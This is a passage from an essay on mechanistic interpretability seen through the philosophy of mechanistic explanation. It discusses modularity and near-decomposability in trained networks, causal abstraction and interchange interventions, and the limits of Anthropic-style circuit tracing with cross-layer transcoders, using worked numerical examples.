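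Saltzer notes that Simon's account describes systems that have survived a long process of evolution, so a computer system that has not yet been through that process need not be hierarchical. MS-DOS and the World Wide Web both had hardly any hierarchy at first. Saltzer also lists drawbacks of hierarchy that Simon's paper leaves out. A hierarchical design may need more components, exclude a useful function, or be hard to adapt to new circumstances.

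Training might also favour separation because an update that improves one behaviour can spoil another. In the worst case, called catastrophic interference, a network loses an old task when it learns a new one. Bechtel reports that the modular design of Jacobs and colleagues avoided this. Separate parts would confine the damage, much as Hora's groups do. But this pressure towards separation may be weak when the training data mix all kinds of text, because the next examples soon correct any harm.

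Training can also remove mechanisms that a network no longer needs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after 112, as hours do on a clock. The network first memorized its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer new examples correctly, using a general method that treats numbers as angles. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then helped eliminate the memorized answers.

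While both methods were present, the researchers could measure memorization by ablating the components of the general method, and measure the general method by ablating everything else. The two methods were therefore at least partly separable. But weight decay penalizes a connection within a group as much as an equally strong connection between groups, so it doesn't specifically favor near-decomposability.

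Even if training produces groups, they may not match the network's layers and heads. Saltzer notes that a book has a physical hierarchy of volumes, pages and lines, and a logical hierarchy of chapters, paragraphs and words. Publishers have reasons to keep the two roughly aligned. If every page held one paragraph from each chapter, a single torn page could ruin the whole book. A transformer in ordinary use never loses a head, so there is less reason for each function to stay within one. Bushnaq and colleagues traced previous-token attention to components that span several heads, which may be an example of such a mismatch.

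### Measurements on ordinary networks

Since theory doesn't settle how modular trained networks are, researchers have tried to measure it. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated image classifiers as graphs, with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the connections. They then used an algorithm to divide the neurons into groups with as little connection between them as possible. They scored each division by a quantity called the normalized cut:

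n-cut = sum over groups of (strength of connections leaving the group / strength of all connections to its members)

The denominator sums each member's connections, so it counts a connection within the group twice. In the example with two pairs, no connections leave either pair before the rotation, and the n-cut is 0. After the rotation, the connections leaving each new pair sum to 0.6, out of a total of 1.8, so the n-cut is 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67. If all four connections were equally strong, the n-cut would be 1.

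Trained networks were typically easier to divide than networks with random starting weights. Training might cause this difference merely by making some weights much larger than others, so Filan and colleagues also compared the trained networks with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. The trained networks were often, though not always, easier to divide than these copies too.

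This is evidence that ordinary training produces some grouping, but it does not establish near-decomposability. That requires interactions between groups to be much weaker than those within them, not just weaker than in a shuffled network. The score also does not measure what the neurons do, so a group could have strong internal connections without performing any task a researcher could name. A different choice of variables could also change the score, as the rotation did.

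Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, instead started with a function and looked for the weights that perform it. They froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that kept some and set the others to zero. Training the mask on one part of the network's task, with a penalty for each weight kept, gave them a subnetwork for that function, which they could compare with the subnetworks for other functions.

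"Are Neural Nets Modular?" (Csordás et al., 2021) distinguishes two properties one might expect of a modular network: it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses the same weights when it needs the same function again. The networks in the study often had the first property but generally lacked the second. For instance, a network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers learned largely separate weights for the two additions, although one adding module could have served both.

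A network with separate copies of a function can still be nearly decomposable, since the copies may hardly interact. But the copies make the network harder to explain, because a researcher who understands one still has to examine the other. Like a circuit search, the method shows only that some set of weights is enough for a function. The intact network may use other weights as well.

### Networks trained to be modular

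Programmers can also add a pressure towards modularity that ordinary training lacks. Long connections are costly in a brain, which may be one reason why neurons that work together tend to be close together. In an ordinary artificial network, by contrast, neurons have no location and all connections are equally long. Liu and colleagues developed brain-inspired modular training to change this. They give each neuron a position in space and add a penalty for long connections, which in simplified form is:

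total loss = prediction error + λ × sum of (|weight| × length)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4 incurs the same penalty as a weight of 2 over a distance of 1. The procedure also occasionally swaps the positions of two neurons if this shortens their connections. The neurons keep their connections, so a swap doesn't change what the network computes and can't by itself make the network more decomposable. But it makes groups visible and reduces the penalty on connections within them, which then affects how the weights develop.

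Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such training makes circuits easier to find. The networks were small classifiers of handwritten digits, trained in five ways:

- with no penalty
- with a penalty on the size of the weights
- with that penalty and one on length
- with the penalty on size and swapping
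- with all three

Nainani looked for a circuit that detects closed loops by copying activations from images of an 8 into runs on images of a 3, which has a similar shape without the loops. The same task also paired 6 with 5. A second task used other pairs to look for one that detects straight lines. Each measurement was an average over 50 samples of 500 images.

Networks with the full training gave better, sparser circuits that took less time to find. The comparison includes networks with only a penalty on weight size, which can help separate the effect of modular training from that of small weights. However, Nainani judged circuits by their performance and number of connections, which don't directly measure how weakly the circuits interact with the rest of the network. A digit classifier is also far simpler than a language model.

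OpenAI tried a more drastic approach on language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuits that could perform 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

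Among models that predicted text similarly well, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. In the quotation mark circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model uses it.

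For a fixed model size, making the weights sparser made the model worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with similar abilities. Part of that difference could come from inefficient methods for training sparse networks, so it doesn't prove that capable models have to be entangled.

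Sparse connections also don't guarantee separate groups. Eight units, each connected to three others with equal strength, could form two separate groups of four, with every unit connected to the other three in its group. They could also be arranged like the corners of a cube, with connections along the edges. Both arrangements have 12 connections, but dividing the cube into two groups of four always cuts at least four connections. OpenAI's smaller circuits are easier to follow, but showing that they are nearly decomposable would take another measurement.

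Neither experiment shows that ordinary networks are modular. If anything, the need for special penalties suggests that ordinary training separates functions less than it could. The special training may also change how a model performs a task, so a clear circuit in a sparse transformer provides only a hypothesis about what a dense one does. Gao and colleagues have begun to connect sparse models to existing dense ones, but they describe those results as preliminary.

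### Parallel mechanisms in language models

Some of the evidence on ordinary language models comes from studies of how they combine several methods on one task. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix of mechanisms" that run in parallel and vary greatly in quality. They compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members work largely alone and only occasionally collaborate. If that is accurate, language models are nearly decomposable at the level of mechanisms.

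One example is how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92, while others compute its last digit. Suppose, to simplify, that the first adds 2 to the score of every number from 88 to 96, and that another adds 2 to the score of every number ending in 5. Then 85 and 92 each score 2, and 95 scores 4. Neither mechanism alone could pick out 95, but a researcher can describe what each does without mentioning the other, and could predict the result of removing either one. Without the mechanism for the last digit, the model should give answers of about the right size but with unreliable last digits.

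Parallel mechanisms can share parts. If two of them used the same attention head, changing that head would affect both. Beckmann and Queloz also say that mechanisms sometimes activate or inhibit one another. In Claude 3.5, the words "Michael Jordan" activate basketball and suppress other sports, while words such as "plays" raise the scores of sports in general. An explanation has to include these interactions as well as the individual pathways.

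Beckmann and Queloz support the wider claim with a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, who split a model's weights into components according to how much small changes to them raise the model's average error. Suppose changing one component raises the error by 1 on each of 100 texts, while changing another raises it by 10 on only one of them. The averages are 1 and 0.1, so the second component looks unimportant even though one text depends on it heavily. When Merullo and colleagues removed components like the second, the model became much worse at reciting training text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

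This is better evidence about ordinary language models than the experiments on specially trained models, because it shows that removing some functions can leave others mostly intact. But part of the result follows from the method, since components that hardly affect the average error are bound to matter little to abilities that most texts require. The study also sorts components by how widely the model uses them, not by how weakly they interact, so two rarely used components could still depend closely on each other.

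Even when one mechanism is separable, the others can override it. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms in which a circuit correctly processed the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content overrode it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid argument about apples being fruit. Someone who studied only the logical circuit could describe it correctly and still mispredict the model's answer, because the answer also depends on how strongly the other mechanisms respond.

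## Model-to-mechanism mapping and causal abstraction

Researchers usually describe a circuit with a much simpler summary. Wang and colleagues, for instance, summarized their circuit in GPT-2 small as a three-step algorithm that removes any repeated name and outputs the one left. Such a summary is an explanatory model of the network, but it could predict the right answers without describing how the network reaches them. Mechanists use the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement to distinguish models that describe a mechanism from models that only predict its output, and interpretability researchers have a similar formal test, causal abstraction.

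### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Otherwise it just redescribes the phenomenon. Their model-to-mechanism mapping requirement covers both variables and dependencies:

- The model's variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organizational features of the mechanism.
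- The dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

Phenomenal models fail this requirement because they describe a mechanism's inputs and outputs, and the factors that modulate it, but leave out its internal causal structure. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) uses the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, to show what such a model can and can't explain. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The law helps explain why the balloon popped, because heating was one of the causes and the law relates temperature to volume. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, citing the law only repeats in mathematical form what the person wanted explained. Answering that question requires a constitutive explanation, which has to mention the molecules.

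"Output the name that occurs once" is a phenomenal model of GPT-2 small. It helps explain why the network completed a particular sentence with "Mary", a name that had occurred only once in it, but not how the network picks out such names. Wang and colleagues' formula for the position and token signals goes further, because its two variables correspond to signals that the S-inhibition heads pass on.

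*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the network's intermediate steps, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require. The usual faithfulness score for a circuit compares only outputs, so it measures behavioural faithfulness.

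### How much a model has to map

Kaplan and Craver's model-to-mechanism mapping requirement only separates models that reveal something about the mechanism from models that reveal nothing, as Siegel and Craver point out. Critics have taken Kaplan and Craver to hold that more detail always makes a better explanation, and they had some grounds for this. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross 2015) quotes Kaplan's 2011 claim that adding mechanistically relevant details "correspondingly improves the quality of the explanation". But that claim covers only relevant details, and Craver and Kaplan rejected the critics' reading in a 2020 paper.

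Which details improve an explanation depends on the phenomenon. The three-step algorithm would better explain why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" if we added that the model marks the repeated name mainly by its position, but not if we added where the computer stores each weight. Some details make an explanation worse. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, borrow an example from the philosopher Yablo, in which a trained bird pecks at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is more specific, but wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one.

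The requirement is also easy to satisfy. Kaplan's version requires only that at least one variable in the model correspond to an identifiable component of the mechanism, and at least one dependency to a causal relation. Someone who described one name mover head correctly and invented the rest of the circuit might therefore satisfy it. Meeting the requirement shows that a model has some explanatory content, but not that most of the model is right.

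### Models that seem to map no components

Ross argues that some good models in neuroscience do not meet the requirement at all. A molecular explanation of why a neuron fires describes how ion channels open and change its voltage. A dynamical model may describe the same event with two equations:

dV/dt = f(V, n)

dn/dt = g(V, n)

V stands for whatever raises the voltage and n for whatever brings it back down. When the two are plotted against each other, one firing traces a loop. In the early 1960s, FitzHugh arrived at a model of this type by reducing the number of variables in Hodgkin and Huxley's more detailed model, so that scientists could see the whole system at once.

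Neurons with different ion channels can produce the same kind of graph. On Ross's view, a dynamical model can explain behaviour that physically different neurons share without representing the causal details of any of them. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) draws on computational neuroscience to raise further difficulties for the mapping requirement.

Siegel and Craver discuss a comparable case, in which network models explain how people retrieve a memory from a partial cue. On their view, such a model is phenomenal if it only summarizes which cues bring back which memories, but it gives a constitutive explanation, however incomplete, if it captures some of the real mechanism's organization, even without the specific neural parts. The same reply arguably applies to the two equations, since V and n each stand for a group of factors with a role in firing, and f and g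 describe how the groups affect each other.

The reply keeps the requirement but weakens it. If "whatever raises the voltage" is specific enough to correspond to something in the mechanism, few successful models will fail to meet it. Ross also has a point about explaining why different neurons behave alike. This requires showing that the differences between their channels don't matter, and mapping a model onto one neuron's channels would not show that. Mechanists can answer as they do for computers made of different materials, by describing the organization that all the systems share. But they then need a more exact account of what it takes for a variable to "correspond" to a group of parts.

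### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues give a mathematical account of such a correspondence. They define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that computes its value from the other variables. By this definition, a neural network is a causal model with a variable for each neuron. A hypothesis about how the network works is a second, high-level causal model with far fewer variables.

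Suppose researchers have trained a network to add three numbers, x, y and z, and suspect that it starts by adding the first two. Their high-level model has one intermediate variable, s:

s = x + y

output = s + z

An alignment connects this model to the network by assigning each high-level variable its own non-overlapping group of neurons and a rule for converting the group's activations into a value of the variable. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment amounts to a combination of three operations: ignoring some neurons, merging others into groups, and treating different activations as the same value. Yablo's example requires the third operation, which treats crimson and scarlet as the same value, red.

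To test an alignment, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, but give the aligned neurons the activations they would have on another input. This is a form of activation patching in which the high-level model predicts the result. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers align the variable s, the sum of the first two, with a group of neurons in a middle layer. On the input (1, 2, 3), s should be 3 and the output 6, while on (4, 5, 6), s should be 9. If they run the network on (1, 2, 3) with the group's activations from (4, 5, 6), the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 if the alignment is correct. If the output is still 6, either the group doesn't carry the sum or the network doesn't use it.

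An output of 12 would be encouraging but would not settle the matter. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so a group that carried any two of the three numbers would also give 12. Taking the activations from (2, 4, 7) instead separates these possibilities:

| What the group carries | Output with activations from (4, 5, 6) | Output with activations from (2, 4, 7) |
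|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x only | 9 | 7 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

Researchers therefore make many such swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the network and the high-level model give the same output. Geiger and colleagues point out that if every input is swapped only with itself, this measure equals ordinary accuracy. A phenomenal model can score perfectly on that test, so only swaps between different inputs provide evidence about the intermediate steps.

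Geiger and colleagues also work through a task small enough to test exhaustively. The network receives two pairs of shapes and must output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and so 81 × 81 = 6,561 swaps for a variable that records whether the first pair matches. They set the network's weights by hand so that it compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results, and they confirm that every swap gives the predicted output.

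In a network trained on the task, the algorithm's variables may not match separate groups of neurons. Researchers then use distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations and makes the swaps along the new axes. With a suitable rotation, the same algorithm fitted a trained network too.

### What the test leaves out

The mapping requirement covers both variables and dependencies. Interchange interventions test the dependencies by checking whether changing the aligned activations changes the output as the high-level model predicts. They are a much weaker test of whether the variables correspond to components, because researchers choose how to group neurons and how to convert their activations into values of the variables, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a group to be a component.

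Suppose a different adding network carries x, y and z in three separate neurons and adds all three in a single step at the end. Researchers align s with the neurons for x and y, and their conversion rule adds the two activations. When z is 3, replacing both activations with those from the input (4, 5, 6) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and using those from (2, 4, 7) gives 9. Every other swap also matches the prediction, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. Yet no part of the network holds x + y, because that addition happens only in the researchers' conversion rule.

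The high-level model is still a correct simplification, as Geiger and colleagues could reply, because x and y affect the output only through their sum. But the same is true of y and z, and of x and z, so three algorithms that add different pairs first would all score 100%. They are compatible as simplifications but conflict about which pair the network adds first, and all three are wrong about that because adding a pair first is an activity this network doesn't perform.

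Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons would also pass the test of causal abstraction, because a high-level model with one variable for each quarter represents the dependencies correctly. The test has no criterion for parts that would rule them out.

### Why alignments need restrictions

The test is too easy to pass if the conversion between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complex. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any given output. For example, if a layer holds x, y and z only in scrambled form, the conversion can unscramble them, replace the sum of x and y, and choose activations that make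 the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. In experiments, even language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task, reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on indirect object identification when the conversion was flexible enough. When the conversion was limited to rotations and similar linear maps, accuracy came close to 100% only in a fully trained model.

Limiting alignments to linear maps therefore helps, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, but they suggest that a good alignment should generalize. When they tested a flexible alignment on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. This check is useful but hard to design, because the flexible alignments in the main experiments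 did generalize to new test data. A mechanist would also want some reason, independent of the algorithm under test, to think that the aligned directions or neurons are parts of the network.

### Which claims interventions support

Even with a well-chosen alignment, a successful intervention supports less than researchers often claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals. Applied to the adding network, it works like this:

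| Finding | Claim it supports | Claim it does not yet support |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier can read x + y from a layer | The layer's activations vary with the sum (association) | The network uses the sum |
| Swapping the group's activations changes the output as predicted, on average | Intervening here has this effect on the inputs tested (intervention) | This is the only place where the network could get the sum |
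| On one particular input, different activations would have changed the answer | The group made a difference in that run (counterfactual) | It makes the same difference on other inputs |

Joshi and colleagues also distinguish uniqueness from sufficiency and necessity. Patching in both directions is a practical step towards showing sufficiency and necessity, but to show uniqueness, researchers must also specify which alternative mechanisms they are considering and rule them out.

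Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but a researcher can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and everything before it the same. The harder problem, which they also raise, is deciding what else to hold fixed. Ablating the name movers has a small effect if the backup heads are free to respond and a large one if they are held fixed. Both results are correct, but they answer different counterfactual questions.

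Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, comparing what each method could establish with what the wording suggested. They found that about half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. One common pattern was to report a patching result as having found "the" circuit. The study inferred the strength of a claim mostly from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely, so it is better evidence about the field's language than about the reliability of its findings, which is also how Joshi and colleagues interpret it.

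Whether researchers can tell two mechanisms apart also depends on which experiments they try. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, swapping the activations of a whole group of neurons can't distinguish a network that computes x + y from one that carries x and y separately until the end. Researchers can distinguish them by comparing the group's activations on the inputs (1, 5, 3) and (2, 4, 3). The first two numbers sum to 6 in both, so if the activations differ, the group carries more than the sum.

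## Replacement models and how-possibly explanations

Researchers who patch activations experiment on the network they want to explain. In circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, researchers first build a replacement model, a substitute for the network that is easier to read. They work out how the replacement model reaches an answer, then check their account against the original network. The replacement model might reach the same answer in a different way. Biologists have long faced the same difficulty, because a model can fit the data closely before anyone knows the mechanism.

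### From how-possibly to how-actually

Machamer and colleagues, and later Craver, place accounts of mechanisms on a scale. A how-possibly explanation describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, with little evidence that they do. A how-plausibly explanation also fits what scientists already know about the parts and their arrangement. A how-actually explanation describes the parts and activities that really produce the phenomenon. An account can move up the scale as evidence for it accumulates, even if its content stays the same. A how-possibly explanation differs from a mechanism sketch, which has gaps, because it can be complete and still be wrong.

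In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse in a squid's giant nerve fibre. They described the flow of sodium through the membrane with:

sodium conductance = maximum conductance × m³ × h

One can read this as a gate with four particles that respond to the voltage independently. Three have to be in place for sodium to pass, and each is in place with probability m. The fourth can block the way, and h is the probability that it doesn't. If m is 0.8 and h is 0.5, the conductance is about 26% of its maximum.

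The equations fitted the measurements closely and predicted the shape and speed of the pulse, but Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this success was no evidence for the particles they had proposed. The four independent particles were a how-possibly explanation, and experiments in the 1970s showed that part of it was false, because the blocking is not independent of the opening. Part of the channel protein plugs the pore, mainly because the channel has started to open.

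### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built replacement models for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They began by training a transcoder, which reads what goes into an MLP and learns to predict what comes out, using only a few active features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

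aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

predicted output of MLP n = D₁ₙ a₁ + D₂ₙ a₂ + … + Dₙₙ aₙ

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k and aₖ holds the activations of that layer's features. The matrices E and D are learned, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training penalizes both prediction errors and feature activity. The largest transcoder had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

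Researchers then run the model with these predictions in place of the MLPs' outputs, leaving the attention heads to work as usual. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, so the output can drift from the original model's.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They fix the attention proportions and normalization scales at their values in the original network, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction was off. If an MLP really added 4.0 in some direction and the transcoder predicted 3.4, they add a constant 0.6. The replacement model's outputs then match the original's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the match holds only for the given input, since the error terms are specific to it. The construction guarantees this match, so it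 isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

With attention and normalization fixed, the input to each feature is a sum, which the researchers can display as an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The strength of an edge is the source feature's activation times a weight, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature for Texas receives input from a Dallas feature with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.6, and from a feature for states with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5. If error terms add 0.4, the total input is 3 + 1 + 0.4 = 4.4.

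Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, whether direct or through other nodes. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand and test the resulting account by changing those features' contributions inside the original network.

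### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Haiku might identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, or it might use a stored link between Dallas and Austin.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features both activate features that promote "Austin". A shortcut also bypasses the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before intervening, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the results.

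| Change to Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, the "say a capital" features hardly change, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | The "say a capital" features weaken and the Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Haiku gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Suppress the Texas features and activate California features | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

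The California features came from the graph for a similar prompt about Oakland. Swapping them in for the Texas features provides the best evidence that the model takes two steps, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect "Sacramento". The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the memorized link.

The suppression experiments are harder to interpret. To suppress a feature, the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Such values never occur in ordinary operation, so the experiments violate the matching condition for interlevel experiments. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such strong interventions because their features capture only part of the mechanism.

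Some of the agreement with the graph is also automatic. When the researchers change a feature, they calculate the new MLP outputs in advance and hold them fixed up to a chosen layer. Within that range, the direct effect on another feature follows from the same weights they used to draw the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that these effects come "for free" and that the informative results are the effects after the chosen layer. A drop in the Texas features after someone suppresses the Dallas features may therefore prove little. The change in Haiku's answer was not guaranteed, and Lindsey and colleagues give such changes the most weight.

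### How much the substitute captures

The largest replacement for the 18-layer model, run without error terms or fixed attention, chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on prompts made for its own study, so the figures aren't comparable.

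The transcoders' average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for Haiku, with 235 active. Two other scores measure how much a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight for influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt. Suppose a graph has three steps and error terms supply 10% of the input at each. Its completeness score is 0.9, but its replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

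The cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement on the text "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The graph from separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the graphs predict interventions. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original network. In a broader test, they perturbed the local replacement model and the original network in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They diverged further with each layer, more in size than in direction. The largest transcoders reconstructed activations best but seemed to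 do slightly worse on this test.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Adding attention to the graphs

Fixing the attention patterns can remove the interesting part of an explanation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally", Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The original method produced a graph in which features for "Sally" promote the answer "Sally", which is correct but doesn't show why the heads attended to that name. The method had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where Haiku chose option B because it attended to "B".

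Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. Before softmax, an attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions, so one can split it into contributions from pairs of features. If the stream at the later position is q₁ + q₂ and the stream at the earlier one is k₁ + k₂, then:

score = q₁ᵀWk₁ + q₁ᵀWk₂ + q₂ᵀWk₁ + q₂ᵀWk₂

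W is the head's W_QK matrix. In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads seemed to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers prevented these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensated. Holding the other heads' attention fixed reduced the number needed by more than half.

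In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to features that mark an answer as correct. The researchers tested this by weakening these features on option B and adding them to another option. They still had to explain how Haiku computes the features.

The extension has two limitations. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer in place of transcoders, so effects that pass through an MLP are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method also explains each position's score separately, although softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others. It can therefore miss that a head attends to "Sally" partly because no other position scored highly.

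*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attended to fewer positions. The retrained model's graphs needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. But these simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and the ordinary GPT-2 may work differently.

Transcoders themselves have improved only modestly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a version that shares a fixed number of active features among the layers. It reached a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617. The replacement score was 0.04 higher than that of a version with the same total number of active features but a set number for each layer. More than a third of the influence on the output still originated in error terms.

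### The same output by a different route

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data could compute its predictions differently from the MLP it imitates. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this mechanistic unfaithfulness and demonstrates it with a very simple network, which turns each number in a list into its absolute value. The network has two neurons for each entry:

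|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so one neuron handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that detected this list and produced the whole answer at once. The original network has no such neuron and processes the repeated list like any other.

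The problem appears in a simplified version with three entries, where the memorizing feature adds up the entries, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places.

| Input | Network's output | Memorizing feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |

On the repeated list, the outputs are identical. The memorizing feature also needs only one active feature where a faithful transcoder needs three, so the penalty on active features favours it. But an attribution graph would show the second output depending on all three inputs, when it depends only on the second. Error terms can't correct this. For the input (1.1, 1, 1), an error term of (0, −0.1, −0.1) would restore the right output but leave the wrong dependencies in the graph. Changing the first input in the original network would expose the mistake, because the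 second output wouldn't change.

Olah reduced the problem by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, which measures how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The memorizing feature disappeared, though some related features remained a little distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doubts that an exact match is the right goal for real networks, because neurons shared by several features create small dependencies that don't matter.

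A transcoder for a single layer can't differ much from the original model's computation, because it has to give the right result after every layer. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same contents in memory after each step, which would probably force them to be the same program. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this restriction, since an early feature can write directly to later layers. The training penalty even favors such features, because it depends on the length of all the vectors a feature writes, concatenated into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, while four separate features that each write one of those vectors have a total length of 4.

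*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a small logical network with a known design. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step routes. Suppose a network first checks whether two switches match and whether another two match, then checks whether both answers were yes. Only four of the 16 possible settings pass. A cross-layer transcoder could have an early feature for each of these four settings and write the final answer directly, without representing the two intermediate checks.

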